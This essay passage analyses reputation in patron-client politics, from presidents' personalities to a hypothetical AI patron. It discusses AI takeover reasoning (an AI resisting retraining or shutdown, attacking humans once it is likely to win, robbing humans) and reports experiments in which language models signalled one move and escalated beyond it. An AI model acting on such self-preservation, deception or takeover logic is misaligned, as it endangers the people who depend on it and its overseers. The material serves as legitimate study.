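Two equally new leaders can behave differently, which time in office cannot explain. In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo attributes such differences to personality, particularly self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to how one appears to others. High self-monitors care about their social status and change their behaviour to improve it, while low self-monitors care more about being authentic and are less interested in managing impressions, or less good at it.

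Yarhi-Milo combines self-monitoring with a leader's faith in military force. She calls leaders hawks if they think force usually works and doves if they doubt it. She expects high self-monitors of both kinds to fight for reputation, although doves may try other means first. Hawks who are low self-monitors may go to war, but seldom to protect their reputation. A client that appeals to credibility is least likely to persuade a dove who is a low self-monitor.

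Keren Yarhi-Milo and Joshua Kertzer tested whether self-monitoring affects people's willingness to fight for reputation. They measured self-monitoring among members of the American and Israeli public with standard questions and presented a hypothetical military crisis, reminding some participants that the international community was watching. Among doves who received the reminder, high self-monitors were significantly more willing to fight for reputation than low self-monitors. Among hawks there was no real difference, as the researchers had expected, because hawks were already inclined to fight.

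In *Roundtable XI-10*, a discussion of the book (Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues, 2019), Michael Poznansky objects that hawks should be inclined to fight anyway only when a crisis matters for other reasons. Hawks who are low self-monitors should hold back in an unimportant crisis, and the experiment did not distinguish between the two situations. The distinction matters for clients because the client with no other value to its patron is the one that depends on the patron's concern for appearances.

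Yarhi-Milo asked 68 presidential historians to answer standard personality-test questions on each president's behalf, considering only the years before he took office. Based on their answers, Kennedy, Johnson, Reagan and Clinton were high self-monitors, and Ford, Carter and the elder Bush were low self-monitors. Truman, Eisenhower, Nixon and the younger Bush did not fall clearly into either group. High self-monitors became involved in nearly twice as many militarised disputes as low self-monitors, after controls for domestic and international conditions, and also started nearly twice as many.

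This is a large difference, but it comes from eleven presidents at most. Ford and Carter also governed just after the Vietnam War, when Congress and the public were reluctant to support intervention, and statistical controls may not fully account for that.

### Carter, Reagan and Clinton

The case studies show what the presidents and their advisers said to one another. Yarhi-Milo treats Jimmy Carter as a dove and a low self-monitor. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser and a high self-monitor, often argued for a show of resolve. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state and a low self-monitor, argued against it. Carter sided with Vance when the Soviet Union intervened in the Horn of Africa in 1977–78. He took a much harder line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but Yarhi-Milo finds that even then he did not accept Brzezinski's argument about reputation.

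Rachel Whitlark, another participant in the roundtable, offers a simpler explanation. Carter may have held back in the Horn of Africa because he did not want to endanger arms control talks with Moscow, whereas after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he thought American interests were in danger. If his view of those interests explains both decisions, there is no need to appeal to his personality.

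Ronald Reagan was a hawk and a high self-monitor. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October 1983, he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted to keep the force in Lebanon to show resolve. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, also a hawk but a low self-monitor, argued for restraint because nothing vital was at stake. Reagan gave in only when it became clear Congress would not let the mission continue. The disagreement between Shultz and Weinberger is better evidence for the theory than Reagan's conduct, because both men believed in military force and faced the same crisis.

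Yarhi-Milo's theory should matter most for leaders like Bill Clinton, who was a dove and a high self-monitor. Carla Martínez Machain cites his response to Somalia as a clear example of a president identifying the country's reputation with his own. In Haiti, he relied on sanctions before threatening to invade in 1994, roughly the order Yarhi-Milo would expect from such a leader.

A client may also influence a president who cares little about appearances through an adviser who cares more. The historians considered Ford a low self-monitor, yet his administration approved more arms for Taiwan after Kissinger warned in 1975 about abandoning another ally, though Ford may have had other reasons.

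Yarhi-Milo thinks leaders who are high self-monitors want to look resolute mostly because it satisfies them, and less because of what they expect it to achieve. If Christopher Fettweis is right that credibility brings no later success, these leaders fight for very little. That would not refute Yarhi-Milo's theory, which concerns who wants a reputation for resolve, not whether having one is useful.

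### Honour and the American South

Before the Peloponnesian War, Pericles told the Athenians that if they yielded to Sparta over something minor, Sparta would immediately make a larger demand. His argument was strategic. It rested on a prediction about what Sparta would do next, which an Athenian could have answered with evidence about Spartan intentions. But an Athenian who found it shameful to take orders from Sparta would have refused even if he expected no further demands. Calculation explains only the first motive, and an AI system might have one of these motives without the other.

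Dafoe defines status as a position in a social hierarchy, which determines what rights, respect and deference an actor can expect. He uses honour to mean an actor's status together with its reputation for resolve. He also cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who judged that standing or revenge was the main motive in 73 of 94 wars. Such judgments are difficult, because leaders seldom fight for one reason and may present an interest as a matter of honour.

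Dafoe and Caughey (2016), in *Honor and War*, use US presidents' regional backgrounds to study honour without having to observe leaders' motives directly. The American South has a well-documented "culture of honour", which places unusual weight on a person's readiness to answer an insult. If Southern presidents bring this culture to office, they should be more reluctant to back down in a dispute.

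The version of the study in Dafoe's dissertation covers 192 disputes from 1816 to 2001, each between the United States and one other country. Eleven presidents counted as Southern because of their birth, upbringing and early careers, and 64 of the disputes began under them. The United States was nearly twice as likely to use force in those disputes as in the others, and nearly three times as likely to win. They also lasted almost twice as long. The published version reports similar figures.

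To check whether this was due to chance, Dafoe and Caughey shuffled the label "Southern" among the presidents many times. In about 3 percent of the shuffles, the differences across all three outcomes together favoured their theory as strongly as the real ones did. They also matched Southern presidents with others who had taken office in similar conditions. Both groups entered about 1.6 disputes a year, so the Southerners do not seem to have governed in more conflict-prone times.

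The result suggests that a leader's background affects how he behaves in a dispute, but it does not show that Southern presidents value honour for its own sake. Dafoe treats honour as an extra penalty for backing down and accepts that this penalty could have several origins. Southern presidents might also believe that other governments draw stronger conclusions from a retreat, or answer to voters who punish leaders for backing down.

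The theory also predicts individual presidents poorly. Carter grew up in Georgia, so Dafoe and Caughey group him with Lyndon Johnson, but Yarhi-Milo puts the two men at opposite ends of her scale. The only American defeat under a Southern president in the dissertation's data came under Carter. Kennedy and Johnson, in turn, pose a problem for Yarhi-Milo's scale. She counts both as high self-monitors, but the historian Fredrik Logevall argues that Kennedy would not have escalated in Vietnam as Johnson did, partly because Kennedy did not see the war as a test of manliness.

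Kenneth Schultz, also writing in the roundtable, lists four explanations for Johnson's escalation that this kind of research would support. Johnson was a Southerner, was a high self-monitor, blamed most threats on outside aggression, and had served in the military but seen little combat. Yarhi-Milo replies that Southern origins cannot explain her results and that none of five other standard personality traits had the same effect. This supports self-monitoring as a separate influence, but a client cannot use it to predict which trait will matter most in a particular president.

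### Blame at home and costs already paid

Many Republicans accused the Truman administration of "losing" China when the Communists won the civil war there in 1949. Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns that losing China had destroyed Truman's effectiveness, and that losing Vietnam would have been far worse. He was explaining a failed war after leaving office, so he had a reason to describe his choices as forced. But the fear is plausible for a president who wanted Congress to pass his domestic programme.

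Fear of blame, like concern for L, is about the future, but the leader is worried about voters and rivals at home, not other governments. A leader can fear blame without any concern for L, since he may expect the opposition to call him weak even when every ally would welcome the end of a commitment.

In *How Leaders Use Foreign Policy Positions to Shape their Personal Images*, Friedman (2022) argues that presidents and candidates can gain by taking positions more hawkish than voters want, because such positions make them look like strong leaders. He supports this with a survey experiment and with archival evidence that candidates knowingly used unpopular policies this way. A client can therefore keep a president's support after the public has tired of it, if dropping the client would make the president look weak.

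Past losses can also give leaders a reason to stay. In July 1965 George Ball warned Johnson that once the United States had suffered heavy casualties, it could not stop short of its full aims without national humiliation. If foreign governments would draw worse conclusions from a retreat after heavy losses, as Army and Air Force intelligence argued in 1968, those losses raise L and a calculating leader should take them into account. But a leader may also carry on to avoid admitting that soldiers died for nothing. That motive adds nothing to the value of staying, because carrying on cannot bring the soldiers back.

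### What the client can collect

All of these motives can raise the cost a leader will accept to keep supporting a client. In the earlier bargaining example, where w was 4, c was 6 and L was 5, the client could demand at most 3 more. If the leader would also suffer a personal loss of 4 from abandoning the client, through shame or blame at home, the limit rises to 4 + 5 + 4 − 6 = 7. The country should leave once support costs more than 9, but the leader will stay until it costs more than 13. The country bears the extra cost, which does nothing for its reputation abroad.

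Better information can correct a mistaken estimate of L, but it has less effect on a personal motive. Even if Johnson fully believed the CIA's reassuring 1967 paper, it didn't protect him from Republicans who would accuse him of losing Vietnam, or relieve his own dread of defeat.

A client that understands these differences will choose its appeal to suit the leader. Predictions about other allies suit a leader who calculates. Praise may work better on one who cares about honour or status, as in the Taiwanese editorial that thanked God for America's sense of justice. A leader who fears blame at home will listen most to the client's friends in the legislature. The wrong appeal can do harm, since a proud leader may take a public accusation of disloyalty as an insult and refuse to avoid looking bullied.

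It is difficult for a client to choose the appeal that will move a particular leader. Yarhi-Milo relied on 68 historians to classify eleven presidents, and they could not clearly place four. An embassy has to judge a leader while he is still in office and trying to manage what foreigners think of him. Many clients will probably try several appeals at once, as Ayub Khan did with the United States, and learn from the response which ones the leader cares about.

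## Whether an AI patron would have reasons to protect its reputation

A president may support a client out of honour or fear of blame at home. These motives come from a human upbringing and a political career, which an AI patron may lack. Suppose a powerful AI system protects and supplies several human communities and is considering ending its support for one of them. Other AI systems of roughly similar power trade with it and can see what it does. No AI system has been in this position, so any answer about whether it would worry about its reputation has to rest on theory and comparisons with human cases.

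The reputational stake, L, depends on how much the patron values the future (δ), how many partners would see the client's case as relevant to their own (N), how likely they are to hear of it (q), how much they would cut their cooperation (s), and what that cooperation is worth (v). Each of these could be higher or lower for an AI patron than for a human leader.

### How much future there is

A president with four years left who ignores what happens to successors counts only four years of losses from a damaged reputation. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a loss of 1 in each of those years is worth about 3.1 today, while the same loss repeated forever is worth 9. An AI patron has no term of office and doesn't age, so it might count the full 9. If it were more patient, with δ at 0.99, the total would be 99.

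This assumes that the system and its goals last. Developers often retrain or replace models. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that retraining or replacement will end the patron's pursuit of its present goals, the patron should multiply δ by 0.7. The total then falls from 9 to 1.7, which makes the AI more short-sighted than the president. The AI would have more reason to care about later years if it expected its successor to pursue the same goals.

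An AI would also have less reason to protect its reputation if it expected to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else soon. Once it can make everything it needs and no coalition can hurt it, the cooperation of others is worth nothing to it. If it expects to reach that point in three years, the total is only 2.4. Its partners may act before then. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the law professor Peter Salib accepts that if humans and AIs can both predict a near date when trade between them will stop being worthwhile, they will reason backwards from it and fight now. The chain store example works the same way, with the reasoning starting from the last town. Salib thinks this reasoning loses its force if the date is very distant or uncertain.

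### Records and copies

Governments can argue for years about what they promised a client and who decided to break the promise. Anyone with access to an AI patron's logs would have much less to argue about, because developers can log every message an AI system receives and every action it takes. That should raise q. But the AI patron might control the logs, and it might also run the networks its clients use to communicate. It might then be able to keep a community's complaint from reaching anyone, whereas the United States could not stop Taiwan's leaders from complaining to other governments.

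Developers can also run many copies of one model. Suppose a thousand copies each look after one community, and one copy abandons its community during a flood. The other 999 communities should be alarmed, because a copy with the same training would probably do the same in the same situation. Foreigners can infer much less about a state's other ambassadors from one who is rude. If observers judge all the copies as one actor, both N and s could be far higher than for a state. The effect is weaker if the copies have different instructions or memories.

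If the developers retrain every copy after the flood, however, the abandonment may be a poor guide to what the copies will do next. New human leaders also get some benefit of the doubt, but they still inherit much of their country's reputation. A retrained model may behave very differently under the same name. Observers would need to know whether the retraining had changed whatever led to the abandonment, and a patron might announce a retraining mainly to make them forget what it had done.

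### What humans could withhold

Humans can punish an AI patron only by withholding something it values. Salib argues that humans may have something to offer even when AIs are better at every task. His example is a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills clients $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, a tax preparer, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the work herself would cost her $1,000 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI might pay humans to sweep its server rooms so it could use its own computing power for something more valuable.

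Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that the wage might be too low for a human to live on, and that explaining a task to a human might take the AI more effort than the task was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen. Even if neither does, such work might bring little leverage. In the example, Alice saves $700 by hiring Betty, so she loses at most that much if Betty refuses to work for her again, and nothing if another preparer charges the same.

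Human leaders, as members of a social species, may also care about their reputation for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns against expecting this of machines. He points out that even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had almost identical brains compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind need not value a good name in itself. An AI without such feelings would suffer no personal loss from abandoning a client, so the client could demand less from it than from a proud human leader. However, training on human writing and human approval might instil something similar.

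### Reading the code instead of the record

Observers study an actor's past because they cannot see how it makes decisions. With an AI system, they might be able to look. The simplest illustration is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, once, whether to keep a deal or break it. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | The other player keeps the deal | The other player breaks it |
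|---|---|---|
| **Keep the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Break the deal** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so both break it and each gets 1. They meet only once, so concern for reputation can't persuade them to keep the deal, as it might if they expected to meet again.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's text. One program keeps the deal if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise breaks it. If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program then breaks the deal. Neither player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The two programs cooperate even though they meet only once and have no record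 of each other's past behavior.

Requiring identical programs is impractical, since one extra space in the text would ruin the deal. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that keeps the deal some small fraction of the time, say 5 percent, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level keeps the deal without looking. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs keep the deal. A program that always breaks the deal would average only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), by Vincent Conitzer and Oesterheld, sets out a research agenda for this kind of game theory, because advanced AI agents may differ from the players that game theorists usually study.

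A human client could lose its leverage if rival AIs can read its patron's code. Suppose the code shows that the patron always keeps agreements with AIs but drops humans when supporting them becomes too burdensome. When the patron later drops a community, the rivals learn nothing from it. Since s is zero for these rivals, the community has nothing to gain by complaining to them.

But suppose the inspection shows that the patron will protect the community as long as this costs less than 20. The community is then safe up to that cost, even if nobody would care whether the patron abandoned it. It still has no leverage, because the patron has no reason to give more than its code requires, but the community may prefer a dependable promise to leverage.

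A promise that everyone can check may still be bad for the weaker side. Tennenholtz showed that readable programs can support many different outcomes, some of them very unequal. In the game above, two programs could specify that the patron breaks the deal 60 percent of the time while the client always keeps it. Each program would break the deal permanently if the other's text departed from these terms. The client would average 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the patron 4.2. The client would accept, because it would get only 1 if both broke the deal.

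Today's AI systems are also much harder to read than these short programs. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also considers "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party might secretly build in a weakness that a less sophisticated party might not know how to look for.

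Humans would probably be less sophisticated than an AI patron. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs may be able to verify one another's honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can, but that humans could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. If so, AIs would not need reputation to judge each other, but humans would have little else to go on when judging an AI.

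### Contracts and trust

Courts also make it possible to rely on a stranger. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and capable AIs choose whether to attack each other or leave each other alone. The payoffs are those in the table above, multiplied by a thousand. AI companies own their systems and have reason to shut down or reprogram any whose goals differ from theirs. An AI that wants to achieve its goals therefore has reason to resist, and each side's best move is to attack first.

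A treaty between humans and AIs not to attack each other would not solve this, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. Humans might sell an AI some computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and a court could enforce a contract that small. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and over time the prospect of further deals becomes worth more than winning a conflict. Even then, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so each side still needs some confidence that the other means to cooperate.

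A promise that only burdens the side making it is open to doubt. If humans promised never to delete an AI, they would give something up and get little back, so the AI would expect them to break the promise once it became inconvenient. When the AI is the patron, its promise to protect humans is likewise hard to believe if they give it nothing, and more credible if they supply something useful.

Filan asked Salib why reputation would not be enough. Someone had stolen Filan's phone in Britain, and going back there to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone was worth. Customers are often in the same position with companies, and rely on the companies' fear of public complaints. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that in larger economies it depends on law. At present, if a company emptied an AI's digital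 wallet, the law would treat the money as the company's own.

Salib also noted that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead, because even an easy conquest takes resources and trade can continue. He accepts that an AI with nothing to fear from humans would fall outside the initial prisoner's dilemma, and that peace would then depend on how valuable humans were as trading partners. An AI that whole communities depend on for protection may have almost nothing to fear from humans. The proposal may therefore help humans most before AIs become their patrons.

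Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the danger depends on how an AI's expected payoff from cooperation compares with its expected payoff from aggression, which may fail. Suppose, using the payoffs above, that cooperation is worth 3, a successful attack 5 and a failed one 0. The AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it is certain to win, it gains 2 more by attacking than by cooperating, and a purely self-interested AI will hold back only if attacking would lose it more than 2 in its dealings with others. If humans can no longer impose that loss, it would have to come from other AIs.

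### Would other AIs think they were next?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that powerful machines would have their own reasons not to prey on humans. Hanson (2009), in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, asks why short people don't kill all the tall people. One reason is that they would wonder whether blond people would be next. A first act of predation makes later ones easier to organise, so everyone has more to fear. He thinks the same reasoning protects retirees, whom workers could band together to rob. Well-integrated groups are safer still, because they would hear of the plot early and could retaliate or suggest other victims. Hanson expects robots to leave humans alone for similar reasons, provided they gain power gradually and keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves.

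Hanson repeated the argument in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of "ems", digital copies of human minds. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, wrote for Econlib (2016) that the argument was much weaker than it looked. Ems would also be a favourable case for Hanson's argument, because they would start with human minds and human friends.

The most direct reply is that AIs could apply the law only among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* compares humans to a hen. If you see a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn, you don't conclude that he will rob you. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and take everything humans own, without inconsistency. The abstract of a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, argues that people value rules because they are forgetful, biased and bad at coordinating on a large scale, so agents without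 these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

The hen comparison assumes that AIs would see a sharp line between themselves and humans, and would all be sure of staying on the safe side of it. Assadi questions this in episode 48 of AXRP (2026), where he imagines three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If the AIs rob humans because humans are no longer useful, the A systems should worry, since newer models will one day make them useless too. They will have savings by then, so they will not want a rule that the useless lose their property.

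Filan replied that the AIs could keep the A systems for as long as they did some useful work. He also suggested that designers could make AIs easier to upgrade than humans, so that they need not become obsolete. Assadi thought that the strongest AIs might not rob humans even if they were safe from robbery themselves, because weaker AIs who saw it happen might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the strong could seize the weaker systems' computers and run more copies of themselves, which human conquerors cannot do. This makes robbing the weaker AIs more tempting, but it also gives the weaker AIs more reason to see the robbery of humans as a warning.

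Assadi's historical examples are less persuasive than the A systems' worry. He asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. But Texans are in much the same position as Alaskans, whereas an AI may not think its position is like a human's. He also cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. But the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone who had any, and did so during a civil war, so the collapse is weak evidence of what happens when a single powerless group loses everything.

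Assadi's account of the Cherokees is more useful, because it involves a broken promise to a much weaker party. President Andrew Jackson's government took land that the Cherokees and other tribes held under treaties. According to Assadi, this made it harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously and worsened later wars. But he gives no example of a European government that trusted American treaties less as a result. For a human client, it matters whether rival AIs would see a broken promise to humans as a sign of how the patron would treat them.

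How much observers learn from a betrayal also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a rival AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the patron keeps its word to everyone, a 30 percent chance that it would betray only humans, and a 10 percent chance that it would betray anyone weaker. When the patron betrays its human clients, the rival can rule out the first possibility, and the chance that the patron would betray anyone weaker rises to 10/(30 + 10), or 25 percent. If the rival had put the chance of a patron that betrays only humans at 5 percent instead of 30, that figure would be 10/(5 + 10), or about 67 percent. If it had assumed from the start that every AI would drop humans when they became a burden, it would learn nothing from the betrayal.

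Human choices could affect these beliefs. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advises people to live among powerful creatures of other kinds and share institutions with them, so that natural alliances include both. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" the obvious way to divide the world. If AIs and humans own companies together and use the same courts, robbing only the humans is harder, and an AI that sees humans robbed has more reason to worry about its own contracts.

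Assadi accepts that none of this applies if a single AI quickly overtakes all the others, since no other agent could then learn from its behaviour. He also says his argument holds only while AIs predict each other's behaviour from past behaviour. Among several AIs that cannot fully inspect each other, reactions to a betrayal of humans would probably vary. The strongest might disregard it, while weaker systems that expect to fall behind would have good reason to take it seriously.

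### The same betrayal before two audiences

A change to the numerical example for L can show how much this matters. Dropping a client still saves the patron 10, δ is still 0.9, and ten other partners are still certain to hear of it. But now five of those partners are human communities, which would cut their cooperation by half, and five are AI systems, which would cut theirs by only 1 percent.

If each partner's cooperation is worth 1, the human communities contribute 9 × 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 22.5 to L and the AIs 9 × 5 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.45. The patron should keep the client, which could demand up to 13 more. But suppose that AIs take over most of the economy, so that each human community's cooperation is worth 0.1 and each AI's is worth 1.9. The total is still 10, but L falls to about 3.1:

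| Value of each human community's cooperation | Value of each AI's cooperation | Cut by AIs | L | Better choice for the patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 23.0 | Keep the client |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1% | 3.1 | Drop the client |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 20% | 19.4 | Keep the client |

The human communities react equally strongly in all three cases, but in the last two their reaction is worth only 2.25 to the patron. The patron's choice then depends on what the AIs conclude, and it should keep the client if they would cut their cooperation by more than about 9 percent.

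Human clients would therefore do better to bargain early. While their cooperation is still worth 1, they could use some of the 13 they can demand to get a promise written into the patron's code, where they and other AIs can check it. If they wait until their cooperation is worth 0.1, they will have to hope that other AIs see the betrayal of humans as a threat to themselves.

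## How current AI models treat reputation in experiments

Experiments with current AI systems offer some evidence about how an AI patron might treat its reputation. Researchers have put language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, into games where other players can see or hear about their past conduct. These games show how much current models protect their own record and how much they judge others by theirs. Both would affect an AI patron's reputational stake, L, since many of its partners might also be AI systems.

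### A nuclear crisis between models

The experiment closest to the Cold War cases is a simulated nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. Both sides chose at the same time from thirty options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number for his own analysis, with 1,000 for the all-out attack, but the models received only descriptions in words.

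Separating announcements from actions let Payne measure how often the models did what they announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude was most reliable when little was at stake, with a match rate of 84 percent below 200 on the scale. Between 200 and 500, where the options include nuclear threats and a first limited strike, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time.

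Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes so that it could exploit that trust later. This is possible, but his measure is loose, because he counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. A model could announce artillery exchanges (60), launch an all-out conventional war (100) and still be counted as matching its signal.

Eight of the thirty options involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models chose none of them in any game. The mildest option they chose was returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

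The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. A side that conceded would therefore usually have lost territory and gained nothing in return. No ally in Payne's game could reward a leader for backing down, whereas Eisenhower could expect Britain and Japan to be relieved if the Nationalists left Quemoy.

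In the scenario most relevant to clients, a territorial dispute had become a test of each leader's credibility with allies. Three pairings played it, with very different results:

| Players | Highest level reached | What that level means | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | Threatening the other side's major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | A nuclear attack on a military base in the other side's homeland | 19 turns |
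| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 125 | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 40 turns |

### The domino theory in the prompt

Some of the models' reasoning resembles that of American officials in 1965. In a game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and then chose a series of nuclear strikes. The copy's argument is much like Schelling's, that commitments depend on one another, and the models' training text presumably contains a lot of Cold War strategy.

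But the prompt for the alliance scenario already described these reactions, so the models did not have to infer them. According to the prompt, three allies were watching and would reassess their security commitments if the leader backed down. Four other countries were deciding which side to join, and appearing weak would "trigger a cascade of defections". One of the two leaders also had a personality profile that listed credibility first among his primary concerns.

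In another scenario, Claude played a declining power and was told in its prompt that backing down "triggers a cascade of challenges globally". It later justified a nuclear threat by almost repeating those instructions, writing that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally".

Payne describes the models as invoking credibility and reputation spontaneously, but on every turn the simulation asked them to assess whether the opponent's signals matched its actions, and showed them a record of the opponent's last five turns. It is therefore unsurprising that they discussed credibility. The experiment shows that models will act on the domino theory after someone tells them it is true, but not that they would come to believe it by themselves, as McNaughton and many of his colleagues did.

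No model played a client. The allies were only described in the prompt, so they could not complain, bargain or leave, and the rules gave them no way to affect who won. The models never had to decide how much support to give anyone.

The two copies of GPT-5.2 read the same warning about defections and hardly escalated. One wrote that its objective was to preserve alliance credibility while keeping nuclear weapons out of the dispute. A model can therefore accept that its allies are watching without concluding that it must fight. Clients of such a patron might get little more than reassuring statements.

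Deadlines seem to have affected GPT-5.2 more than being watched by allies did. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted from GPT-5.2's past behavior that it would again do less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, and a simulated accident escalated them into all-out nuclear war.

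Payne says GPT-5.2 had turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon. But GPT-5.2 signaled exactly the strikes it chose that turn, and Gemini could not see the signal in time. GPT-5.2 may have become more aggressive just because it was about to lose. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, some of which threatened the country's survival, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2's restraint when it had plenty of time poorly predicted what it would do at the end.

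Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of his tournament with the new ones. It had only 21 games, three of them about alliances, so even a repeat with the same models might produce different results. Related work has continued with *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which examines the effect of the prompt's language and notes that Payne's simulations were all in English.

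### Strangers with a record

Simpler games make it easier to isolate the effect of reputation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to cheat. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and the others involved contributing to a shared fund, trusting a partner with an investment, and competing with a rival seller through repeated undercutting. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a smaller Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with reasoning (working through the problem in writing before answering) and without it. Each was prompted to maximise its own points.

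In a single game with no added arrangements, every model except GPT-4o almost always cheated. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. The models could play the same partner repeatedly, or meet a new partner each round and see that partner's record. They could also hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew, or sign contracts that moved points between players based on what each did.

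The results below show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models obtained. Zero is the score they would have had if everyone had cheated, and 100 percent is the score if everyone had cooperated. The percentages measure points, so they can differ from the share of choices that were cooperative.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain obtained |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% |
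| New partners, with each partner's record | 32% |
| New partners, with the records of their earlier partners as well | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Reputation helped, but only about half as much as playing the same partner again. The figures for repeated play and both versions of reputation are uncertain by 10 to 14 points, so the difference between 32 and 23 percent may mean little. Contracts did best, as one might expect, since they pay players for cooperating and do not depend on strangers' opinions.

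Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement in the table that adds something to the single game can support full cooperation among selfish players. With repetition or reputation, the players must expect enough further rounds, and the proof for the simpler version of reputation uses a weaker notion of equilibrium. The models' difficulty with reputation must therefore come from how they played.

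One problem was that the models gave players little reason to build a good record. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They did punish bad behaviour, cheating 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had just cheated, so players had reason to avoid a bad record.

Changing partners also makes a record harder to interpret. Suppose A has cheated several players, so B refuses to cooperate with A. C then meets B and sees only that B refused to cooperate last time. If C refuses too, B suffers for having punished a cheat. The fuller records were meant to prevent this by showing C what A had done, but the models did no better with them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly. Of the models' explanations for their choices under reputation, 58 percent mentioned uncertainty about what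 the other players intended.

In a further test with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the formula for L predicts.

This comparison matters because clients' warnings are about third parties. The models did fairly well at cooperating with repeated partners, which is the position of a client that can punish its patron directly. But a client with nothing to withhold has to rely on strangers who judge the patron by its record, and current models are much worse at cooperating on that basis.

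### When the model thinks someone will know

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave better when others will find out what they did. They had models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. Half the time, the prompt said that the model's choice would change its public score and that future opponents would see the choice. The other half, the prompt said the choice was anonymous and nobody would record it.

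Three reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public. Two instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering, cooperated only 3.9 points more often. If an AI patron behaved like the reasoning models, it would stand by about 12 more of every 100 clients when its decision was public. In most cases, publicity would not change the decision.

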